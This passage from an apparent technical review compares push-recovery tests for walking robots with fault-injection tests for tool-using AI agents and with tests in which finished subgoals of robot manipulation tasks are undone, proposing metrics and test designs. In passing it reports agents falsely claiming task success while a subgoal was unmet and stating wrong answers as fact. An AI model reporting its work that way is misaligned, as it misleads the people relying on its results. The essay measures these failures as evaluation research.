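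Iannillo and colleagues also had to choose which faults to inject, as push testers choose pushes. They took the mix from 57,240 discussion threads in public tool projects, where permanent failures with an error message made up 65.6% of the usable reports. A mix based on reports is closer to real conditions than an invented list, but people rarely report a fault that disappears by itself. They therefore treat the mix as a stress test and do not claim that it shows how often faults occur in use.

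A push that lands always changes the robot's momentum, but a fault in a tool has no effect if the agent never calls that tool. In 55 of Iannillo and colleagues' 450 fault-injection runs, no fault occurred. Excluding those runs raises the drop in score from 60% to 67%, but it also removes 17 runs in which the agent gave a plausible answer without calling any tool. A report should therefore give both figures.

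The framework can also hide a fault from the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several frameworks that handle tool errors automatically, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. In one of Gupta's experiments with a temporary request limit, GPT-4o mini completed 21 of 48 runs without an automatic retry and 46 of 48 with one. A fault test therefore measures the model and its framework together, as a push test measures a controller and a body together, and a report of a fault test has to describe both the model and the framework.

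A routine test can also become too easy. In Gupta's later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every observed case that allowed recovery, so those cases could no longer be used to compare the agents. People who test humanoid robots respond to this problem by pushing harder, but an agent tester first has to decide what counts as a harder fault.

### Grading faults without a newton-second

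Impulse puts every short push on one scale, but nothing similar converts a timeout and a corrupted price into the same unit. Studies use several substitutes:

- *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects tool calls at random with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and performance falls as the probability rises. This varies how often faults occur and not how bad each one is. A longer task also meets more faults, since a 20-call task at 0.1 has two on average and a five-call task has one half the time.
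- Iannillo and colleagues distinguish faults that disappear after one call, faults that come and go, and faults that stay until someone repairs the tool.
- *ParaRecover* grades errors by how far they have spread.

A more general candidate is the number of extra steps a competent agent needs to undo the damage and finish the task. A timeout that clears immediately adds one repeated call. A lost tool adds the difference in steps between the original route and the shortest alternative. This measure does not depend on the agent under test, and a tester could plot success against it, as push tests plot recovery against impulse.

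Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, come closest to having this number. They built 400 tasks as graphs of tool calls and listed every valid route through each, so they know the minimum number of calls from the fault to the end of the task. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Their results also suggest that the work needed to repair a fault does not measure its severity. Some of their faults affect only the first call, so one repeated call repairs them, whether the fault is an error message or a believable wrong result. On average, agents recovered from 81.4% of these error messages but only about 28% of the wrong results, even with a prompt that warned them about tool failures.

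A measure of repair effort leaves out the effort of finding the damage. An agent that receives a wrong but plausible number may have no reason to repeat the call. *SSCBench* (2026) separates runs where a later tool call reveals the true value from runs where none does, even if the fault and the outcome are the same.

Kaynar and colleagues' results show the same problem with lasting faults. Whether an agent cannot open a file or receives only half of the file's rows, it has to find another source because repeating the call does not help.

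| Fault | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

The truncated data led to more correct answers but also more than twice as many false ones. Which fault is worse depends on how much harm a false answer does, which a step count does not measure.

A fault's timing also affects its severity. Sah and colleagues cut the connection either before a tool made its change or after the change but before the confirmation arrived, so the agent got no confirmation in either case. Repeating the call is safe in the first case, but in the second it can charge a customer twice. Two commercial models with simple automatic retries recovered from 78.44% of the early faults and 21.48% of the late ones. Checking for the change before retrying takes about one step, so the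 repair took little work in both cases.

Finally, the effort needed to repair a fault depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Kaynar and colleagues normally blocked agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted the block for the permission fault, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while that of Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Some damage, such as a payment that nobody can reverse, cannot be repaired, so the effort needed to repair it has no finite value.

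Testers can therefore use repair cost to compare faults that match in whether the agent sees an error message and whether the fault comes before or after a change. They can check that a repair exists with the method from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which replays a recorded run up to a chosen point, applies a known repair and reruns the task's own checks.

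Severity is easier to grade within one type of fault. A tester can make a tool fail one, two, four or eight times before it works, or remove 5, 20 or 50% of the rows from a table. Varying the number of failures would quickly show the effect of a framework that retries three times, because the model would never see one or two failures.

### Faults during training

Language-model agents learn to use tools partly from recorded runs. If those runs go smoothly, the agents get as little practice at recovery as a walking policy trained without pushes. *PALADIN* (2025) inserts seven kinds of failure into existing recordings and uses GPT-5 to write the recovery steps, producing more than 50,000 examples. According to Kraishan, training on these examples raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%.

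*Agentic-DPO* (2026) inserts a wrong action and its correction before a randomly chosen step of an expert's recording, and rewards only the step after the correction. The method is closer to the recorded recoveries of robot arms than to random pushes, because the agent copies a recovery that another model wrote. Unlike the towel-folding recordings, it avoids teaching the mistake. But the correct next step is the same as if the mistake had never happened, so the agent practises continuing after a repair but not finding the error.

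Training software agents by trial and error at the scale of push training would take a lot of computation. One of Rudin and colleagues' walking policies is pushed about 300,000 times in training. Kaynar and colleagues' agents took 11 steps per run on average, so 300,000 runs with one fault each would take 3.3 million calls to a model far larger than a walking policy.

More caution can also reduce an agent's performance, as it can a robot's. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor, a stronger model with automatic checks that could tell the agent to reconsider. Across all four models, false answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, however, false answers fell by 6.9 percentage points and correct answers fell by 5.7. An agent trained with faults could become similarly hesitant, so tests should report its score without faults alongside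 its recovery rate. They should also include types of fault absent from training, since an agent may only learn to recognize certain error messages.

### Counting the steps to recovery

Steps are a better measure of an agent's recovery than seconds, which depend on how busy the servers are. Kraishan subtracts the average number of steps in fault-free runs of the same model and task, just as a fair recovery time for a robot arm excludes the time the task takes without a disturbance.

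Zhu and colleagues define the recovery cost of a successful run as 1 − c*/c, where c is the number of calls the agent made after the fault and c* is the smallest possible number. An agent that takes 10 calls where 4 would do scores 0.6. Every failed run scores 1, which has the same drawback as a fixed penalty for falls. Reporting the share of tasks that an agent solves within 0, 2, 5 and 10 calls of the minimum would avoid this drawback.

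A low step count can also mean that the agent missed the fault. In Kraishan's tests, wrong values added only 0.56 steps, about the same as a timeout, but agents did not treat them as a problem in 41% of runs. The limit of 15 tool calls also hides some of the extra steps, because 23.2% of fault-free runs and up to 31.7% of faulted runs ended at that limit.

A step late in a long task also usually costs more than an early one, because the model processes the conversation history for each new call. For an operator who pays for the model's use, the better measure may be the extra cost per correctly finished task, including money spent on failed runs.

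## Where the comparison fails for tasks made of separate subgoals

The tests of arms and software agents described so far mostly disturb the step in progress, such as a grasp or a tool call. A disturbance can also undo a finished step. Suppose an arm has to put a cup in a cupboard, put a plate beside it and close the door. Each of these three subgoals is either done or not done. After the plate goes in, somebody takes the cup out and leaves it on the counter. Nobody has touched the arm, and its joints are where they should be, but the first subgoal is no longer done.

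### Task state

The argument that this differs from a push has four steps:

1. A walking controller has one goal that is always active, which is to follow the commanded motion without falling.
2. Its body state, meaning the positions and speeds of its parts, largely shows what to do next. After a push, the controller reads the new body state and acts on it as before, so it needs no separate recovery plan.
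3. A task with subgoals also has a task state, the record of which subgoals are done at a given moment. A disturbance can change the task state without moving the robot.
4. Recovery then means noticing that a finished subgoal has come undone, deciding what to redo and in what order, and redoing it. Sometimes nothing can restore it.

A camera can often show the state of the task, such as a cup on the counter. But it doesn't show the cup while it is pointed at the plate, whereas a gyroscope registers every shove.

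Readings from the arm can also look normal while the task goes wrong. In a simulated test in *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, controlled an arm putting a bowl with an onion in it into a microwave. The arm lost its grip during the insertion, leaving the onion on the turntable and the bowl on the floor. *Alignment Drives Reuse* concludes that a hand can reach its target while dropping a filled bowl, so task progress can go down as well as up. In a sink-rinsing task, the gripper's readings indicated that it was holding something, but the hand barely moved when the model told it to turn the spout. Readings from the hand could not confirm that water was running.

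### Three subgoals at 90% each

If the policy completes each of the three subgoals with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finishes the whole task with probability 0.9³, or about 73%.

Now suppose somebody takes the cup out in every run where the policy has stored both the cup and the plate, and the policy notices half the time. To succeed, it has to store the cup, store the plate, notice the loss, store the cup again and close the door. The probability of this is 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 33%. The success rate has fallen by more than half, although the policy performs each movement as reliably as before.

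Most of that drop comes from failing to detect losses. A policy that always detected them would succeed 66% of the time, so the extra movement accounts for about 7 percentage points of the drop and the missed losses for about 33.

In disturbed runs, better movements therefore help less than a better chance of noticing. If each subgoal succeeded 99% of the time, the policy would finish 97% of undisturbed runs but only 48% of disturbed ones, and even with perfect movements it could not finish more than 50% of disturbed runs. With the original movements, raising the chance of noticing from 0.5 to 0.9 would let it finish 59% of them.

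Checking every subgoal before stopping would also help. If the policy missed the loss at first but always found it in a final check, it would have to open the door, store the cup and close the door again. Assuming the same 0.9 probability of opening the door, it would succeed 53% of the time.

Current systems do not always make that check. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-6 Astra in 510 simulated household, shop and assembly episodes. The agent ended 21 of its 273 failed episodes by claiming success while a subgoal was unmet. In seven of those, it had loaded the dishwasher but left the door open.

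The calculation is optimistic in assuming that storing the cup a second time is as easy as the first. As a rough illustration, if the second attempt succeeded only 64% of the time, as π0.5 did from the off-course states in *RoboRecover*, the whole task would succeed in about 23% of disturbed runs.

### Size, timing and the lack of a steady motion

As with software faults, no single number like impulse measures the removal of a cup. The same act, taking the cup out of the cupboard, can have very different effects:

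| When somebody takes the cup out | Movements the task now needs | Success if the policy always notices |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 73% |
| After the plate goes in, with room left for the cup | 4 | 66% |
| After the plate goes in, where the plate blocks the cup's place | 6 | 53% |
| After the door closes | 6 | 53% |
| At any of these moments, and the cup ends up out of reach | Cannot finish | 0% |

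The number of extra movements is a rough measure of severity, with the same weakness as the number of extra steps for software agents. It also depends on how the robot arranged things before the disturbance. For example, a choice the policy made a minute earlier may determine whether the plate blocks the cup's place.

The timing of a push matters too, but a tester can cover it by sampling a few moments in the stride, because strides repeat. A task passes through each of its stages once, and after each subgoal the tester has one more completed subgoal to undo. Even if the tester undoes only one subgoal per run, a task with three subgoals has six combinations of moment and undone subgoal, and a task with ten has 55.

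A walking robot also has a steady motion to return to. Under the criterion of Wang and colleagues, it counts as recovered once its speed and heading are right again, even if it is on a different path. An arm has no such motion. Returning to its posture before the disturbance would not complete the task, because the cup would still be on the counter.

*Grana* (2026), which describes a method for scoring progress through long tasks, includes a recording of a robot that had finished six of nine subtasks and lost a screw while working on the seventh. The robot picked up a drill, brought it to the empty hole, put it back and reached for the screw again. During these 19 seconds its progress score stayed at 6/9, but a measure of the arm's motion would have registered little wrong. Regrasping and inserting the screw took another 10 seconds. *Grana* worked out the progress score from the recording,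 as a training example for a reward model, so the case doesn't show that a model can score progress this well by itself.

### Partial success

A push test usually has two outcomes per trial, but a task with subgoals can end partly done. Of the 273 episodes that Yao and colleagues' agent failed, 188 earned partial credit. On a task with three detergent bottles, the agent averaged 0.80 out of 1 but completed the task in only 55% of episodes.

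The value of partial credit depends on the task. If a robot puts two of three bottles on the shelf, the owner still benefits, but if it fills a dishwasher with bowls and leaves the door open, none of them get cleaned.

When a completed subgoal can be undone, the score also depends on when subgoals are counted. *RoboCasa-Shift* uses a program that tracks each run through an ordered list of subgoals. Once the simulator confirms a subgoal, the program marks it as done and never checks it again. In the cupboard example, a policy that closed the door without noticing that the cup had been removed would score three out of three. A check at the end would give it two out of three, and the task itself would count as failed.

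The tracker suits its purpose of showing how far a run got before it failed. The benchmark also keeps the official test of whether the whole task succeeded, so it would record the failure. However, the tracker would not show which subgoal was missing. The benchmark's disturbances are changes to lighting, camera angle, image sharpness and starting position. None of these directly undoes a subgoal, although a policy with poor visual input may still knock something over.

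Time limits can also turn a recoverable loss into a failure. In a shopping task that Yao and colleagues tested, a learned policy working alone needed 4,161 to 4,876 of the 5,000 allowed simulator steps in its successful episodes. At 30 steps a second, that leaves between 4 and 28 seconds to redo anything. When an agent shared control with the same policy, delegating most of the steps to it, success fell from 60% to 5%, and all 19 failures ran out of time. Failed handovers between the two hands and repeated attempts used up much of the time. A test that undoes a subgoal has to allow enough time to redo it, or it mainly measures how fast the policy was before the disturbance.

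### Footsteps, stairs and a juggling robot

Walking has separate parts too. A foot either lands in time or it doesn't, and a robot shoved back down a stair has to climb it again, which amounts to an undone subgoal. A robot that falls has to get up before it can walk, and the single policy of Fu and colleagues does both without a label for the current stage. Push testers don't need a separate record of these stages because the body state shows them, as when a robot that has not got up yet is lying on its back.

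Control theory also has a general method for chaining separate stages, called sequential composition, which relies on each controller's region of attraction. *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* (2023) defines this region as the set of states from which the controller will settle into its intended behaviour. For a standing robot that cannot step, this is roughly the set of states with the capture point over the feet.

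In *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (1999), Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek used such regions to build a robot that juggles. A person throws a ping-pong ball towards an arm with a flat paddle. The arm has to bat the ball over a thin beam and bring it to rest on the paddle at a chosen spot. No single controller could do all this, so they combined eleven: nine that juggle the ball towards different places, one that takes the bounce out of it, and one that holds it still.

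One controller "prepares" another if its goal lies inside the other's region of attraction. The method works backwards from the end of the task:

1. Start with the controller whose goal is the goal of the whole task.
2. Add every controller that prepares it, then every controller that prepares one of those, and so on.
3. Rank the controllers by when they joined the list, with the final one on top.
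4. While the robot runs, always use the highest-ranked controller whose region contains the ball's current position and speed.

People often picture a controller as a funnel that guides many starting states towards one goal. In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016), two funnels can be joined when the outlet of one lies inside the inlet of the next, and they then behave as one larger funnel. Koolen and colleagues' limits for stopping within N steps follow the same logic.

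The method needs no plan and no memory of earlier steps. If something knocks the ball back, its new state falls in an earlier controller's region, and that controller takes over at once. If the ball jumps ahead, the robot skips the controllers in between.

Burridge and colleagues succeeded in 49 of 60 throws. They then added low-ranked controllers as safety nets, with larger regions that they had not proved safe, and succeeded in 57 of 60. In the second set, the ball escaped from the catching controller 55 times, and the robot recovered it 52 times. Each escape undid a stage of the task, and the robot went back to juggling. With wild throws it succeeded in only 23 of 60 trials, but most of the failures were throws that the arm couldn't reach in time.

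Other researchers have used the idea for walking and manipulation. Westervelt and Grizzle (2002), in *Sequential Composition of Walking Motions for a 5-Link Planar Biped Walker*, chained controllers so that a model of a two-legged robot could walk at several speeds. *Surprisingly Robust In-Hand Manipulation* (2022) describes a robot hand that turns a cube with a sequence of movements, each leaving the cube in a position from which the next one works.

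The method also suits the cupboard task. A program can check these rules from top to bottom, many times a second, and follow the first one that applies:

- If the cup and plate are inside and the door is closed, stop.
- If the cup and plate are inside, close the door.
- If the door is closed, open it.
- If the cup is inside, put in the plate.
- Otherwise, put in the cup.

If somebody takes the cup out, the last rule applies at the next check. Engineers often write such programs as behaviour trees, which arrange checks and actions in order of priority. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) shows that the Fallback node, a standard part of these trees, does the same job as Burridge and colleagues' method if its branches are in the right order.

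Feedback control can handle separate subgoals. In the worked example, a feedback program with reliable checks would raise the chance of noticing from 0.5 to nearly 1.

### Where chaining stops helping

Chaining controllers depends on knowing the current state. Burridge and colleagues measured the ball's position 60 times a second, but their software still sometimes misjudged it. In the first 60 runs, the robot switched to an earlier controller 98 times because of a wrong estimate and switched back before the next hit. A cup behind a closed door is harder to track than a ball in the air, and a camera can't show whether a cook has already salted the soup.

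Many learned policies have a short memory, so they can lose track of what they have done. *HELM* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that put a mug in a cabinet at step 12. By step 47, the images it received no longer showed the placement, so it tried to place the mug again. A policy needs to remember what it has done and check that the result is still in place, because somebody may have taken the mug out.

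The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of subgoals. Three subgoals that can each be done or undone give eight task states, and ten give 1,024, without counting where each object is. Burridge and colleagues chose their controllers by hand for one ball. *Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution* (2020) points out that defining regions of attraction in advance requires a long analysis of everything that might happen, and that the analysis applies to only one task. Its method works out the regions while the robot runs.

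Each controller also has to preserve what the others have achieved. In the juggling task, the ball was the only object, so moving it forward could not disturb anything else. With several objects, the movement that puts the plate in must not knock over the cup. In the detergent task of Yao and colleagues, a bottle tipped over or fell in 19 of 20 episodes while the agent was reaching for, grasping or carrying one. In one episode, the agent put away the first of three bottles with 11 commands. The second bottle then fell during a single long movement, and the agent spent its remaining 92 commands on that bottle and the third, which slipped on the way. The episode ended with two bottles in place.

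Finally, Burridge and colleagues limit their claim to disturbances that leave the robot's model of the world valid. Their example of a disturbance outside this limit is an assembly robot's parts tray arriving empty. If the cup breaks, no controller's region of attraction contains the new state, however many controllers there are.

### Damage that the robot cannot undo

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied irreversible changes mainly because they can interrupt training. A robot that practises on its own, with nobody to put things back, stops learning when it pushes its only object off the table. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) uses a broken vase as the extreme case and proposes learning from experience which changes are hard to reverse.

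*Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates whether an action is reversible using precedence, a simple measure from earlier work by Grinsztajn. For an action that leads from one state to another, precedence compares how often each state comes before the other in recorded runs. The action is probably irreversible if the second state nearly always comes after the first, and probably reversible if the two come in either order about equally often.

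The measure is misleading for subgoals because it depends on the policy that made the recordings. In smooth demonstrations, the cup is always on the counter first and in the cupboard later, so storing a cup looks as irreversible as breaking one, although anyone can take a stored cup out again.

Whether damage can be undone depends on the robot as well as on the damage. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognize irreversible states, and the agent asks a person for help when the classifier predicts one. In one of its tests, a simulated running robot counts as being in an irreversible state whenever it flips over. Fu and colleagues' humanoid gets up by itself, so its falls are often reversible.

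Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, sort irreversible changes into five classes:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | Something falls off the table and out of reach |
| Hardware | An overloaded motor burns out |
| Cooperation | An object drops into a gap that neither of two arms can reach |
| Material | Grains scatter too widely to collect |
| Order | Somebody tapes a box shut before putting the contents in |

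The last class occurs only in tasks with several steps. Two subgoals are in the wrong order and one blocks the other, although nothing is broken or lost.

Shaik and Venkataraman test whether a state is recoverable by saving the simulator's exact state, trying a set of recovery routines, and then restoring the saved state. They describe the resulting labels as conservative because a state counts as irreversible only if every attempt fails. But recovery may be possible even when every attempt fails, so some recoverable states may be labeled irreversible.

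Push-recovery tests count a robot as recovered when it returns to the state it started in. A robot that has cracked an egg into a bowl can't return to that state, and doesn't need to, because it can still make the omelette. A test of tasks made of separate subgoals has to measure whether the robot can still finish the task from its current state.

Each irreversible task in the benchmark has a reversible twin. In one task, an arm moves objects near the edge of a table, and the twin adds a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach, that catches whatever falls. When nobody reset the scene, learning policies ended in an irreversible state in 10% of runs with a wide margin at the edge and 95% with a narrow one. The rate in the twin was always zero, which is true almost by definition because the shelf removes the irreversible state. Comparing how often the policies complete the task in each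 version would be more informative, and such pairs would work well for testing subgoals that have been undone.

A robot should also be able to recognize that it can't continue. In one of Yao and colleagues' episodes, an apple fell outside the arm's reach, and the agent kept requesting positions underneath the table and behind the robot's own base. In other episodes, the agent stopped early and reported that it could not finish. It did this 24 times in one setup and 33 in another, both of which let it hand control to a learned policy, and each time it named a lost object. A push test has no equivalent outcome, because a robot that falls gets no credit for reporting it. In a household, if a cup is out of reach, correctly reporting that is the best available result.

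Software agents can recover more easily than robots, which can only try to reverse their actions one by one. In *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), an agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, put one box in place and then moved back and forth without making progress. It asked to return to a saved point from after that box had reached its target, and solved the puzzle from there. The return was exact and carried no penalty in the game, and the choice of saved point determined which completed subgoals were kept.

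### The experiments that come closest

Zeng and colleagues come close to a deliberate test. In long simulated tasks from LIBERO, they introduced a disturbance at a random boundary between two subgoals, either moving an object by up to 5 cm or switching the gripper between open and closed. Their test, LIBERO-Recovery, is separate from the *LIBERO-RECOVER* set of recorded recoveries. The policy OpenVLA succeeded in 58.4% of undisturbed runs and recovered in 12.3% of disturbed ones.

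The disturbance does not always undo a finished subgoal. For example, a mug that moves 5 cm inside a cabinet is still in the cabinet. In other cases the loss may be permanent, as when a gripper opens over the floor and drops its object out of reach. The 12.3% averages over both kinds of case, so it doesn't show how often the policy could restore a finished subgoal.

Their comparisons help to separate causes:

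| Version of the policy | Undisturbed success | Recovery after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58.4% | 12.3% |
| Told which subgoals are truly done | 72.4% | 28.5% |
| HELM, planning forward from the disturbed state | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| HELM, returning to an earlier state first | 81.5% | 54.2% |

Telling the policy the true task state more than doubled its recovery rate, but it still failed in most disturbed runs. At least for this policy, then, noticing that the task state has changed is only part of the problem. HELM, which adds a memory, a program that predicts failures and a recovery routine, did best when it first returned to an earlier state, which assumes the robot can reverse its actions. For real robots, Zeng and colleagues recommend the version that continues forward instead, but they have tested both versions only in simulation.

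Zeng and colleagues' breakdown of 83 failures by cause warrants some caution. Their shares of 41%, 33% and 26% add up to 100%, although they say that 18% of the failures had more than one cause. They may have counted causes rather than failures, but they do not explain this.

Yao and colleagues describe an agent that accidentally undid a subgoal it had finished. The agent had to put a teacup on its saucer and a teapot on a tray. In one case, its later movements knocked the cup off the saucer, and it went back and carried the cup towards the saucer again. The agent completed this task in 85% of episodes, compared with at most 45% for the eight learned policies. This difference doesn't show that the learned policies fail to notice undone work, because in the examples shown, π0.5 never finished moving the cup and another policy moved only the teapot.

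*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long simulated tasks, assigns a single cause to each subgoal that is incomplete at the end, such as losing an object before lifting it or never touching it. As tasks got longer, the failures that grew most came from the program that chooses the next subgoal and from subgoals the robot never started. This fits the worked example, in which good movements could not make up for failing to notice a loss. *LADDER* also records whether each subgoal was done when the robot moved on to the next one. A subgoal that was done then but not at the end must have come undone in between, so the data for counting undone subgoals already exist.

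### What a test would need

A test for such tasks has to undo a chosen subgoal at a chosen moment, just as a push test fixes the size and direction of the push. In the cupboard task, the tester could wait until the plate is in, then take out the cup and put it back on its starting mark. Its position matters because a cup lying on its side would also test a new grasp.

The test also has to track the task state throughout the run and allow each subgoal to change from done back to not done. In simulation, this takes a few lines of code per subgoal. On a real arm, contact switches on the door and under the spot where the cup belongs would be enough, as would an overhead camera and a person with a checklist.

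The overall recovery rate is not enough. Consider two policies that each reach the moment of disturbance with the cup and plate in place:

| | Notices | Stores the cup again | Closes the door | Recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 50% | 90% | 90% | 40.5% |
| Policy B | 90% | 50% | 90% | 40.5% |

Policies A and B have the same score, but A needs to look around more often and B needs practice at grasping. The test should therefore report separate results for noticing, replanning and redoing.

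Noticing is the hardest to score because it isn't directly visible. If an agent gives reasons for its actions, the tester can read them. Yao and colleagues' agent mentioned a slip, a drop or a displaced object in 302 of 510 episodes, and they separately identified lost grips from the gripper's readings. Matching these two kinds of record event by event would give a noticing rate. If a policy gives no reasons, the tester has to infer noticing from movement, such as the gripper going back to the cup within 30 seconds.

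That inference needs a control. A policy that puts the cup away twice in half of all runs, whether or not anyone has removed it, would appear to notice half of the removals. In runs where nobody touches the cup, the policy would also go back to the cup's old place half the time. The noticing score should therefore be compared with the rate of needless repeats in those undisturbed runs.

Replanning means choosing the order of the remaining work. If the plate blocks the cup's place, the policy has to move the plate first, and if the door is closed, the policy has to open it first. Among runs in which the policy notices the loss, the score is the share in which it chooses an order that can work, even if its movements then fail. The tester needs to include some arrangements in which the obvious order fails, since otherwise every policy that notices the loss will pass.

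The tester measures redoing as the share of attempts that restore the subgoal, and compares it with the same policy's success rate on a first attempt with the cup in the same position. The tester can also tell the policy in words that the cup is out, to measure how well it redoes the work when it doesn't have to notice the change itself.

Each score is based on fewer trials than the one before. With the probabilities in the worked example, 100 disturbed trials require about 123 runs, because in the other runs the policy fails to store the cup or the plate. If it notices half of the removals, it makes 50 attempts to store the cup again. With 45 successes, the 95% range for the redoing score is 79 to 96%. Testing all six combinations of moment and subgoal, with 100 disturbed trials each, takes about 770 runs, or more than 38 hours at three minutes per run. Starting every run with the cup and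 plate already inside would save time, but then the policy would have no memory of putting them there.

Some trials should also make the task impossible, for example by moving the cup beyond the arm's reach. In these trials, the robot should promptly and correctly report that it can't finish the task, and leave the plate in place. Without them, a policy that searches for the cup forever would get the same score as one that stops when it can't reach the cup.
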